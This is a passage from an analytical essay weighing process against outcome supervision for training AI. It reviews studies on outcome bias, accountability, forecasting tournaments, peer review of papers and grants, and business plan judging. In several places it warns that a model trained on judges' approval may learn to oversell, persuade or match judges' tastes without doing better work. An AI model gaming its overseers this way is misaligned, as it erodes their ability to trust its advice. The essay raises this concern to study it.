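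The first experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people and found the same bias.

Baron and Hershey accept that results can sometimes be relevant. A result can reveal something the decision maker knew and the judge didn't. It can also improve the judge's estimate of the odds for similar decisions, but this usually takes a long series of results. The two invented advisors' products succeed 55 and 50 per cent of the time. If a client has no idea which advisor she hired, one success raises the chance that she has the better one from 50 to 52 per cent. She would need about 1,100 launches to tell them apart with a one-in-twenty risk of error.

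This affects process supervision because the judges are people. A developer who has them score old business plans, whether to find out who judges well or to collect training data, should hide how each plan turned out. Otherwise the scores will partly reflect luck, even though they look like judgments of the reasoning.

### Early experiments that favoured process

Unlike Baron and Hershey, who studied the person doing the judging, a separate group of researchers has studied the person being judged. As Sluga recounts in *Hour of Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that laboratory studies put people in a "social vacuum", where nobody would ask them to defend a decision. Researchers began telling some participants that they would have to explain how they reached their judgments (process accountability) and others that only the accuracy or success of those judgments would count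 (outcome accountability).

People judged by their process usually did better than people judged by their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge other people's attitudes, and those judged by their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things they called 70 per cent likely were true closer to 70 per cent of the time. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people judged by their process were less likely to keep putting money into a failing course of action. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe both findings as typical of the experimental literature, and cite the large review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, for the general pattern.

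Psychologists have offered two main explanations. One is that answering for results is stressful, and people under stress think more rigidly. The other is that holding people to results gives them no help in achieving them. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they could not tailor their reasoning to the audience and considered more sides of the question. Employees usually know what their boss likes and can conform to it. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. People in the process groups often expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while many in the outcome groups were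 simply offered a bonus.

The objection about the audience is more serious for an AI than for an employee, because a model that trains on thousands of scores can work out the judge's preferences, which a person can't do with a stranger in a one-hour experiment. So a developer can't count for long on any benefit that people get from not knowing what the judge wants.

Even in the laboratory, the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability consistently helped when each cue contributed separately to the answer. This advantage did not extend to tasks where the meaning of one cue depended on the others, as when a low price helps to sell soap but hurts the launch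 of a perfume. Patil and colleagues go further and say that outcome accountability improved performance on the second kind of task, but De Langhe and colleagues' own summary claims only that the advantage of process accountability does not generalise. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit from process accountability.

Having to justify a choice can also make it worse. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under process accountability were swayed by the decoy effect, where adding a clearly inferior option makes the option it most resembles look more attractive. One plausible reason is that people can easily justify that option to an evaluator by pointing out that it is better than the decoy.

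Most of these studies lasted a single session and used tasks in which chance played little part and the experimenters knew both the right answers and the best way to reach them, none of which is true of strategy or policy.

### Ten months of forecasting

A much longer experiment favoured judging people by results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, used a forecasting tournament that IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They gave probabilities and written reasons, and could update both until each question was resolved.

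All the forecasters first took a 90-minute course on forecasting, which covered skills such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on their process, their accuracy or an equal mix of both. Some forecasters worked alone and others in teams.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from forecasters' behaviour, including how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their written explanations. The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years of the tournament. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who read the explanations without seeing the forecast probabilities and rated how useful they were and how well they applied the course. About eleven people rated each explanation.

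The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, her score is 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.5, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 2.

The table gives the accuracy of each group's average forecast. The third column gives the probability that someone would have to put on the correct answer to every two-answer question to get the same score. The last column shows how often raters changed their own forecasts after reading a group's reasons.

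| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the correct answer | Readings that changed a rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

Forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.411, but Chang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The researchers had recruited them separately, with fewer entry requirements, and gave them no training or feedback. The lack of training probably explains little of the difference between them and the accountable forecasters, since those judged by results did about as well without training as with it.

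The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts. Still, when raters updated after reading an explanation, they moved in the right direction 85 per cent of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written it. Process accountability helped people share what they knew, which matters in an organisation, but it didn't make each piece of advice more valuable. A buyer who chose forecasters by how convincing they were would have favoured the least accurate group.

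### Why results helped, and when

On questions that opened early in the season, individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate, but on later questions the outcome group was more accurate. Chang and colleagues had predicted that standard practices would protect beginners from obvious mistakes, while people judged by results would be freer to experiment and keep what worked.

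The experiment shows the gap growing but doesn't establish why. Forecasters who reported using more of the course's techniques were more accurate in all three groups, yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, did worst. One possible explanation is that a habit that accompanies good forecasting loses some of its value when people adopt it to earn a score. A developer who rewards an AI for citing evidence or considering alternatives, because good analysts do, could run into the same problem.

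The outcome group's advantage may also have more mundane explanations. That group received a new accuracy score whenever one of its questions resolved, about three times a month, while the process group received its scores monthly. Chang and colleagues also had only one chance to design the process score, and they acknowledge that a better one might have closed the gap. Among individuals, the difference was small, and on a second measure of accuracy it was not statistically significant overall.

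For a developer, the most useful comparison is between the group judged on process and the group judged on both process and results. The difference between them corresponds to the competitiveness lost by supervising process alone. It was 0.033 on the Brier score, or roughly two percentage points on the correct answer, when results arrived several times a month. For individuals, it was close to zero early in the season, when forecasters had seen few results.

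I think the early part of the season is the best evidence in these experiments that slow feedback reduces the disadvantage of process supervision. The evidence is indirect, because nobody varied the delay itself and the process group had advantages that a judge of five-year strategies would lack. Its scoring system drew on three years of resolved questions, and more than a third of the participants had competed the year before. The process group also learned how its questions resolved, although those results didn't affect its scores, whereas an AI under strict process supervision might not learn the outcomes at all.

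A forecaster saw three scores a month, or about 30 over the season. A company that launches two products a year, each taking five years to succeed or fail, would need about twenty years to see as many results. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold with fewer opportunities to learn from feedback. They consider their findings most relevant to moderately uncertain problems, such as forecasts one to two years ahead.

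The studies differ in too many ways to show exactly when the advantage switches from process to results. People judged by process did better in short experiments where a known method worked and each piece of evidence could be weighed separately. People judged by results did better over many months, when conditions changed and the answers to questions kept coming in. Slow strategic work has little feedback, like the short experiments, and no reliable method, like the long ones, and none of the experiments tested that combination.

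### From people to AI

A person who has to answer for her process keeps her own aims and decides how hard to try, whereas training changes the model itself. If process accountability helps people through lower stress or a feeling of being respected, a developer therefore has little reason to expect the same benefit for an AI. Even among people, accountability doesn't always have the effect its supporters expect. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, which covered 3,266 managers at one company, found no evidence that an accountability measure narrowed those gaps.

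People also learn more from a result than whether they were right. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a missile test can read why it didn't happen and revise her view of the whole region. In the simplest form of outcome supervision, a model gets only the score. Thirty results might therefore teach a person a good deal but a model very little, unless the developer also tells the model why each one happened.

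The tendency to become more persuasive is more likely to carry over to AI models. Forecasters became better at convincing their readers when readers' ratings counted toward their score, even though they were only trying to do well in a tournament. A model trained on judges' ratings gets far more practice at earning them than any forecaster had.

A developer has a stronger reason to want results when the AI knows things its overseer doesn't. Baron and Hershey excluded such private knowledge from their experiments by telling the judges everything the decision maker knew. Outside the laboratory, they say, results are most useful as evidence when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge about that knowledge. Both could be true of an AI advisor. It may have read thousands of documents that its overseer hasn't, and training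 on her approval favours overselling. Her judgment is then least reliable when she most needs results to check it, and in a slow field she will have to wait years for them.

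## Whether judgments of research predict how it turns out

Scientists score one another's proposals and papers before anyone knows what will come of them. Funders and conferences keep the scores, so researchers can compare them with outcomes years later. This makes research a good place to measure predictive validity in a slow field. Most of the correlations are low, between about zero and 0.2, partly because the records rarely cover the work that reviewers turned down.

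### Trying out ideas that reviewers had already scored

The most direct way to test a judgment about an idea is to carry out the idea. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to do this with ideas for prompting language models. Experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, wrote the other 24. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, with no indication of who wrote it. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method.

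Expert reviewers had scored the written ideas before anyone tried them. After the projects, which could take up to three months, 58 reviewers from a similar pool scored the finished papers. They also didn't know whether a person or an AI had come up with the idea. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
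|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the experts' on every measure before the experiments and lower on every measure afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on all four measures, but the change in ranking is less certain, because none of the differences in the final scores is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Si and colleagues find significant differences on everything but novelty when they count all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about who has better ideas.

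Training a model on the first set of scores would have rewarded it for proposing ideas like the AI's, which turned out no better than the experts' and possibly worse. The AI's ideas had not been optimized for these reviewers' approval. Training on that approval would probably have widened the gap between how good an AI's ideas looked and how well they worked.

Si and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reviewers seeing the results. Without them, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers who saw the results noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements.

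A more careful judge could have caught some of the problems beforehand. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, which a quick search would have revealed. Six others called for human ratings of the outputs, which the researchers replaced with automatic ratings to save time and money. At least one of those six had scored high on excitement partly because it promised ratings by native speakers. But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the scores of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas.

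Within each group, the early scores were weak predictors of which ideas would do best. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the AI's. For excitement about the AI's ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found most exciting at first tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. With only 24 ideas, however, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether the judges had modest foresight or none.

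The final score is also still an opinion. It draws on experimental results, but it doesn't measure whether anyone will use the method in five years. All the ideas concerned prompting, which suits short and cheap projects. The researchers spent fewer hours on the AI's ideas, an average of 94 compared with 113 for the human ideas, although reviewers found the two groups of papers equally faithful to the original ideas.

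Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may propose ideas that hold up better. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) found that nine later models still proposed a narrower range of ideas than researchers do. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the human ones. But the paper compared only the kinds of ideas, not how they turned out.

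### Two committees and seven years of citations

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) covers far more papers and a much longer delay. Cortes and Lawrence were programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2014, and sent a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The correlation between the two committees' average scores for each paper was 0.55.

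People forecast this result fairly well. Before the chairs announced it, Cortes had guessed that the committees would disagree on 25 per cent of papers, and Lawrence had guessed 20. The median forecast on SciCast, a site for predictions about science, was around 30. The true figure was about 26. But they were forecasting one average over many papers, which is easier than predicting which papers will matter.

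Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. They used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 9 citations to 99 counts as much as going from 99 to 999. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

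Reviewers had also answered a question about whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, those answers correlated with citations at 0.16, so asking directly about the future helped a little. The best predictor, at 0.25, was how confident reviewers felt in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

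This complicates training an AI on such judgments. Clear writing may help a paper succeed, but a language model can learn to write clearly without having better ideas. Reviewers' confidence would then be a poor guide to the AI's work, even though it correlated with citations for papers people wrote.

### What selection does to a correlation

Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers observe only the cases that passed a selection. It could make reviewers appear worse at judging strong papers than weak ones, even if they judge both equally well.

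Suppose eight projects receive scores from 1 to 8, and later earn 6, 1, 2, 9, 10, 5, 6 and 13 citations, in that order. Each extra point goes with one extra citation on average, and the correlation is 0.61. Suppose a funder supports only the four projects with the highest scores, which earn 10, 5, 6 and 13 citations. Each extra point still goes with one extra citation on average, but the correlation falls to 0.35 because the scores now differ much less while luck varies as much as before.

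A standard formula gives the size of the fall. Let r be the correlation among all the cases, and let u be the spread of scores in the selected group divided by their spread among all the cases. If the link is equally strong throughout, the correlation in the selected group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

In the example, u is 0.49, and the formula gives 0.35.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed to predict who would complete pilot training. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success, but only 0.18 among the 13 per cent of applicants who scored best. Someone who saw only those applicants might have rejected a very useful test.

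Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, suggest that range restriction also explains the near-zero correlation among accepted NeurIPS papers. The formula allows a rough check of this. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, u is 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. A correlation of 0.30 among all papers would then fall to 0.22 among rejected papers, which matches what Cortes and Lawrence found. Among accepted papers it would fall to 0.15, but they found 0.05, which is about two standard errors lower.

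Range restriction therefore explains much of the difference between accepted and rejected papers, but perhaps not all of it. The rest fits Cortes and Lawrence's view that reviewers are better at judging weak papers than strong ones. It could also be due to chance or to the simplicity of the formula, which predicts a correlation of 0.34 for Thorndike's selected pilots, when he observed 0.18. The figure for rejected papers is uncertain too, because Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of them, and those may well have been the weakest.

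### Two readings of the same grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a far larger record. Panels of scientists score each grant application, and the NIH converts the scores to percentiles, with the best applications near zero. One analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 found that those with better scores tended to produce more publications, citations and patents. It compared grants considered by the same panel in the same year and adjusted for each applicant's past record. Grants that scored about ten percentile points worse received about 15 per cent fewer citations.

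In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, percentile scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one picked from the less-cited half only 54 per cent of the time.

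The analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point was associated with a difference of 9.6 citations, so ten points were associated with a difference of 96, about a third of the average grant's 291 citations in the full dataset. But citations had a standard deviation of about 600. A score is therefore very little help in predicting whether one grant will do better than another, though using scores to choose among thousands of grants makes a considerable difference.

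A developer who trains an AI on judgments is more like the funder with thousands of grants. Even if each score is nearly worthless by itself, the scores can still push the AI in a useful direction, because training averages over many of them. This works only if the scores continue to predict success for the proposals the AI learns to write.

The same spread makes it hard to learn from results. A funder would need about 600 finished grants of each of two kinds to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 96 citations between them, using the usual test of statistical significance. With 50 finished projects, a developer could easily conclude that the worse kind was better. Even weak judgments can therefore compete with scarce results, at least when the measure of success varies this much.

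Neither analysis establishes how good the reviewers are. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective. Later grants would therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations, even if reviewers had no foresight. The original analysis largely avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

Other features of the system make reviewers look worse than they are. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17.4 per cent. It made about 15 per cent of the awards out of order, passing over applications with better scores. Staff chose the most promising applications among those with worse scores and negotiated changes to them, such as dropping a flawed experiment. The grants with worse scores were therefore better than typical applications with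 those scores. Lindner and Nakamura argue that a proper test would fund projects at random from the whole range of scores. They worked at the NIH centre that ran most of the reviews, so they had an interest in defending it.

Without such a test, any estimate for the full pool of applications depends heavily on its assumptions. If the quality that reviewers perceive follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth implies about 0.19 among all applications. If every percentile point matters equally, it implies about 0.41. The lower estimate is much more plausible, because the second assumption implies that an application at the 50th percentile would earn 384 fewer citations than one at the 10th, and the average grant earns fewer than 384 in total.

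Both analyses suggest that reviewers' scores are most useful among the best-rated grants. Fang and colleagues found that grants with a score of 2 or better received significantly more citations than those with poorer scores, but that from 3 onwards the differences largely disappeared. In the original analysis, grants scored near zero had twice the expected number of papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent as grants at about the 10th percentile. This is some evidence against the worry that judges always mark down exceptional work, as Byrnes expected them to do with AlphaGo's move 37. However, nobody knows what the rejected applications would have produced, and the strangest ideas may be among them. Even among grants with a score of zero, 17 per cent produced no citations.

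### Screening first and drawing lots afterwards

Some funders have decided that reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals. *Research Funding*, which argues for a modified lottery, calls the American system "inadequate for prioritizing which applications to fund". New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some grants partly by lottery since 2013. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, list the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation among the funders that have since done the same. In the most common version, reviewers reject proposals below a threshold, and the funder draws at random from the rest.

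Low predictive validity is not enough to justify choosing by lottery. Goldberg and colleagues prove that even when scores predict quality weakly, a funder who knows the probabilities relating the two can do at least as well on average with some fixed rule as by drawing lots. They argue for lotteries because funders usually don't know those probabilities and may want to limit how badly things could go. Fang and colleagues argue, more practically, that a lottery would let reviewers stop spending time on distinctions they can't make.

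A developer could copy the first half of this procedure by using judges to reject clearly flawed proposals and giving all the others the same reward. The AI would then have no incentive to make an acceptable proposal look slightly more impressive, but it also wouldn't learn which acceptable proposals are better. In the mixed form of supervision that Ought describes, a predictor of long-term results would choose among the acceptable proposals, and it would need data on outcomes.

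Si and colleagues propose a similar predictor for research, a model trained on the results of past experiments to estimate whether a new idea would work. They would use its estimates to rank ideas or to reward the AI that writes them. The model could score an idea before a researcher spends a hundred hours on it. But it would be trained on outcomes, so a developer restricted to process supervision could not use it as the reward.

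Lotteries also produce better evidence about how well judges predict results. When a funder draws at random from all proposals scoring above a low threshold, some with middling scores receive money by luck. The funder can later compare their results with those of the highest-scoring proposals, without worrying that staff chose the best of the middling ones.

### What citations leave out

The NeurIPS and NIH comparisons both measure success by citations. Lindner and Nakamura object that authors often cite a paper because it helps persuade readers, not because it is sound. New and striking results attract more citations than careful studies that find little or nothing, and researchers have failed to reproduce some papers with more than 1,000 citations. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations don't show whether companies or governments use the work.

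Reviewers' scores therefore correlate weakly with citations partly because the reviewers were judging something else. NeurIPS told its reviewers to consider whether a paper was technically sound and clearly written as well as important. The NIH asked about the approach and the investigator as well as the significance of the project. A reviewer who marks down a striking result because the method is weak may be right, but if the paper goes on to collect hundreds of citations, her score will count as a failed prediction.

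Citation counts can also make reviewers seem better at predicting a paper's value than they are. If reviewers and later readers share a taste for fashionable topics, the papers that reviewers score highly will be cited more, whether or not they have lasting value. Cortes and Lawrence warn about a similar problem with agreement between judges. Two committees that accepted papers according to the length of their reference lists would agree almost perfectly even though both were wrong. A developer who used citation records to train an AI would reward it for whatever attracts citations, including striking claims that don't hold up.

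### Where reviewers predict best

The table puts the results on a common scale. Its last column gives the chance that the better-scored of two pieces of work also has the better outcome, where 50 per cent is a coin toss. This chance is calculated from the correlation, assuming that scores and outcomes follow bell curves.

| Work and source | What stood in for the outcome | Delay | Correlation | Chance of picking the better one |
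|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas (Si and colleagues) | Reviewers' score for the finished paper | Up to 3 months' work | 0.16 | 55% |
| AI's ideas (Si and colleagues) | Reviewers' score for the finished paper | Up to 3 months' work | −0.09 | 47% |
| Accepted papers (Cortes and Lawrence) | Citations | 7 years | 0.05 | 52% |
| Rejected papers (Cortes and Lawrence) | Citations | 7 years | 0.22 | 57% |
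| Grants with scores of 20 or better (Fang and colleagues) | Citations | 5 to 33 years | 0.09 | 53% |

After correcting for range restriction, the correlation across all the work reviewers see is probably higher, about 0.2 for the grants and 0.3 for the conference. Even 0.3 only equals the correlation of the weakest judge in the break-even example, whom a simple predictor with five good features could match using 14 finished cases. These figures are averages over many reviewers, some of whom may be much better than others.

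Adding reviewers would help only a little. The two NeurIPS committees' scores probably matched each other much better than they matched how the papers turned out. If the differences between committees were purely random, averaging the scores of an unlimited number of committees would raise a correlation of 0.30 only to 0.30 / √0.55, or about 0.40. The rest of the gap from a perfect correlation comes from luck, the flaws in citations as a measure, and mistakes that reviewers share.

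Reviewers seem to predict best at the extremes. They can pick out some of the weakest papers and a few of the strongest grant applications, but have trouble with everything in between. Srinivasan and Morgenstern cite an estimate that 30 to 45 per cent of NeurIPS submissions in 2015 and 2016 fell into a "messy middle", where agreement between reviewers was close to random.

This creates a problem for process supervision as an AI improves. Early in training, many of its proposals will have serious flaws, which judges can teach it to avoid. Once nearly all its proposals are respectable, judges have to choose among them in the range where their scores predict results least well, and further training will mostly teach the AI what the judges happen to like.

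## Whether judgments of business plans, policies and medical care predict results

Citations are a doubtful measure of good research, so reviewers may have more foresight than the correlations between their judgments and citations suggest. Business has more objective measures of success, such as whether a firm survives and what it earns. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone used these to test how well the judges of a large business plan competition in Nigeria predicted success.

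### Three years after a business plan competition

The competition, YouWiN!, attracted 23,844 applications in 2011. After a first screening and a four-day course, 4,517 applicants submitted detailed business plans averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges with local business experience scored the plans without knowing who wrote them, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The organisers gave 1,200 applicants grants averaging almost $50,000. They chose 480 of these winners by score and picked the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

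Three years later, McKenzie and Sansone had results for more than 1,050 winners and as many non-winners. They analysed the two groups separately because the grants helped firms survive and grow. Among the non-winners, the judges' scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits. A sample this large would probably have revealed even a correlation of 0.1. Among the winners, firms with higher scores had slightly more employees, but they had also received larger grants, and the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for grant size.

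Range restriction may explain some of this, since the weakest applicants never reached the judges. But the judges still saw large differences between the plans, giving scores from 2 to 91 out of 100. Plans with very low scores did no worse than the rest, although they should have done worse if the judges were good at spotting bad plans.

The organisers had taken the precautions a developer might take with rubric grading, or scoring work against a written list of criteria. They trained the judges on sample plans and gave them a template with ten criteria. An independent team marked 204 of the plans again, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original. The two teams were therefore about equally generous on average, but this did not show whether either could predict success.

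One of the ten criteria, the applicant's ability to manage, predicted all four outcomes among the non-winners but none among the winners. The judges' overall impression of a firm's promise predicted nothing useful in either group.

McKenzie and Sansone then tried to predict the results without the judges. They fitted models to 80 per cent of the firms and tested them on the rest. Assuming that every non-winner would survive was right 58.8 per cent of the time, and predictions based on the judges' scores were no more accurate. A model based only on the applicant's score on 12 abstract puzzles was right 67.1 per cent of the time. Machine learning methods given 566 facts about each applicant were right between 60.2 and 66.2 per cent of the time.

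More data would probably not have helped the models much. They had just over 800 firms to learn from. One method's predictions for non-winners were clearly worse with fewer than 250 firms but barely improved after 600 or 700, which is more results than most investors ever see.

The best predictors in these data would also make a poor reward for an AI. Men in their thirties who did well on the puzzles were more likely to succeed, but a predictor based on age, sex and ability would give the same score to every plan an AI advisor wrote for the same client. In this case, even hundreds of results would have given Team B, whose engineers can use any training method, very little to train on. However, McKenzie and Sansone did not have the text of the plans, and a model that could read them might have found more useful predictors.

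The judges may have been slightly better at finding exceptional firms. The firms they scored highest included 13 to 16 per cent of those that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, while a random choice would include 10 per cent. The models' top picks typically included about 20 per cent. But each test sample had only about 21 top firms, so the difference could be due to luck.

### Inventions with a better record

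Experts did much better at a Canadian service that assessed inventions for a fee. An analyst spent five to seven hours on each idea, compared it with similar ones in a library of past reviews, and graded it on 37 criteria, such as profitability and the cost of tooling. A group of colleagues then agreed on an overall rating, from A for ideas worth developing to E for ideas the inventor should drop.

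Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, surveyed the inventors by telephone to find out what happened to 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993. Only 60 ever had any sales. The share with sales was 71 per cent for ideas rated A, 24 for B, 20 for C, 4 for D and 1 for E. If A, B and C count as predictions of success, the predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with reaching the market.

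Some of this could be self-fulfilling, because the service advised the inventors of 73 per cent of the ideas to stop, and inventors who gave up could not make any sales. But that would not explain why, among ideas that reached the market, those with higher ratings had better returns. The median return was 26 per cent for ideas rated A or B, −13.2 per cent for C and −28.5 per cent for the few rated D.

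The ratings later became less predictive. Of 465 ideas assessed between 1994 and 2001, 40 reached the market, and about two-thirds of those had been rated D. The analysts had almost stopped giving the top rating. The correlation for this period, calculated in the same way, is only about 0.15. A developer who had measured the service's predictive validity on the earlier ideas would have greatly overestimated it for the later ones.

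Even in the earlier period, the analysts were better at ranking ideas than at judging their chances. Of the 148 ideas they rated A, B or C, 103 failed. Åstebro and Koehler suggest that the analysts looked closely at each idea and a few similar cases, but paid too little attention to how rarely inventions sell. The analysts had little opportunity to learn this, because they followed up past ideas mainly by clipping newspaper articles, and nobody gave them the overall success rate until 1997.

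A short rule can reproduce much of what these experts do. Astebro and Elhedhli's *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* tested a rule that counts a project's good and bad points separately and uses the two totals to predict whether it will reach the market. The rule matched 91.8 per cent of the experts' correct forecasts and correctly predicted 86.0 per cent of outcomes in a later sample. The second figure is less impressive when most ideas fail. If nine in ten fail, predicting failure every time is right about 90 per cent of the time, but it doesn't help an inventor choose between ideas. Still, the result suggests that a developer could write down much of what these experts know as a rubric.

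### Start-ups that change their plans

A mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offers a cleaner test, because the founders never learned how highly the mentors rated them. The service sent a short summary of each new idea to its mentors, usually more than a hundred experienced entrepreneurs and executives, and asked who wanted to work on it. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, followed 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012.

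By the summer of 2014, 22.4 per cent of the ventures had reached regular sales. A venture that attracted one standard deviation more interest from mentors was about 5.4 percentage points more likely to do so, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13. Most of this difference remained after controlling for factors such as industry and whether the founders had applied for a patent. However, the mentors were choosing work that appealed to them, and might have predicted sales better if the service had asked them for a forecast.

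The results differed by industry, which the overall figure doesn't show. Ventures that interested more mentors were clearly more likely to succeed in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but the mentors' interest barely predicted success in consumer products, web services and business software. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) reports the same difference in a sample of 537 ventures.

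Scott and colleagues suggest that this is because ideas change more in some industries than in others. A software company can test a product cheaply and replace it if customers dislike it, so the product it sells may have little in common with the one the mentors read about. A company built around a patented medical device can't change its product as easily. In the research-heavy industries, the mentors' interest predicted success best for ventures that already had patents pending or drew on academic research, which fits this explanation.

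I think the fact that plans may change is a good reason to judge an AI's work one step at a time. A judge who scores a five-year plan for an app may be scoring something nobody will carry out. In Karnofsky's version of process supervision, the judge assesses only the next step, so she doesn't have to foresee every change of plan. By contrast, the judges in Nigeria and the mentors at MIT had to assess a whole venture from one document.

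The MIT mentors were better at spotting strong ventures than weak ones, the opposite of the conference reviewers. Ventures in the bottom three-fifths for mentor interest had similar chances of success, and those in the top two-fifths had higher chances. Mentor interest did not predict success among ventures that had raised money from professional investors. The reviewers likewise could not rank papers that had already passed another selection.

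In the research-heavy industries, interest from mentors with little or no experience of the venture's industry predicted success, while interest from industry experts did not. Scott and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise is a handicap, because each venture had only a few specialists to assess it. They think the mentors could predict success because many varied opinions were combined.

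Averaging opinions can also discard information. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, a study of venture competitions, Gius gives the example of Airbnb, which some investors dismissed as outlandish before it succeeded. If a proposal that splits the judges is more promising than one they all consider fairly good, a developer who rewards an AI only for its average score will train it to write the second kind.

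### Why the judges' records differ

The Canadian analysts had several advantages over the Nigerian judges. They spent about ten times as long on each case and discussed it as a group. They saw ideas that nobody had screened, including some with obvious technical flaws. Their question was also easier. An invention took about a year and a half on average to reach the market, and any sale counted as success, while the Nigerian firms had to survive and grow for three years.

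No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which matter most. The Canadian ratings became less accurate even though the same senior analyst remained in charge, so a careful procedure cannot be the whole explanation. The judges in Nigeria could not see applicants' age or sex, but McKenzie and Sansone showed that this does not explain the poor results, because models that ignored both still did better than the judges.

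Judges in other competitions may have more information. McKenzie and Sansone cite a study of firms in Ghana in which Fafchamps and Woodruff found that judges' scores and survey answers each helped to predict growth. Most of those firms were well established, and past sales are some guide to future sales. An AI advising an existing company could also use sales records, but a new venture has none.

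### Predicting what a policy will do

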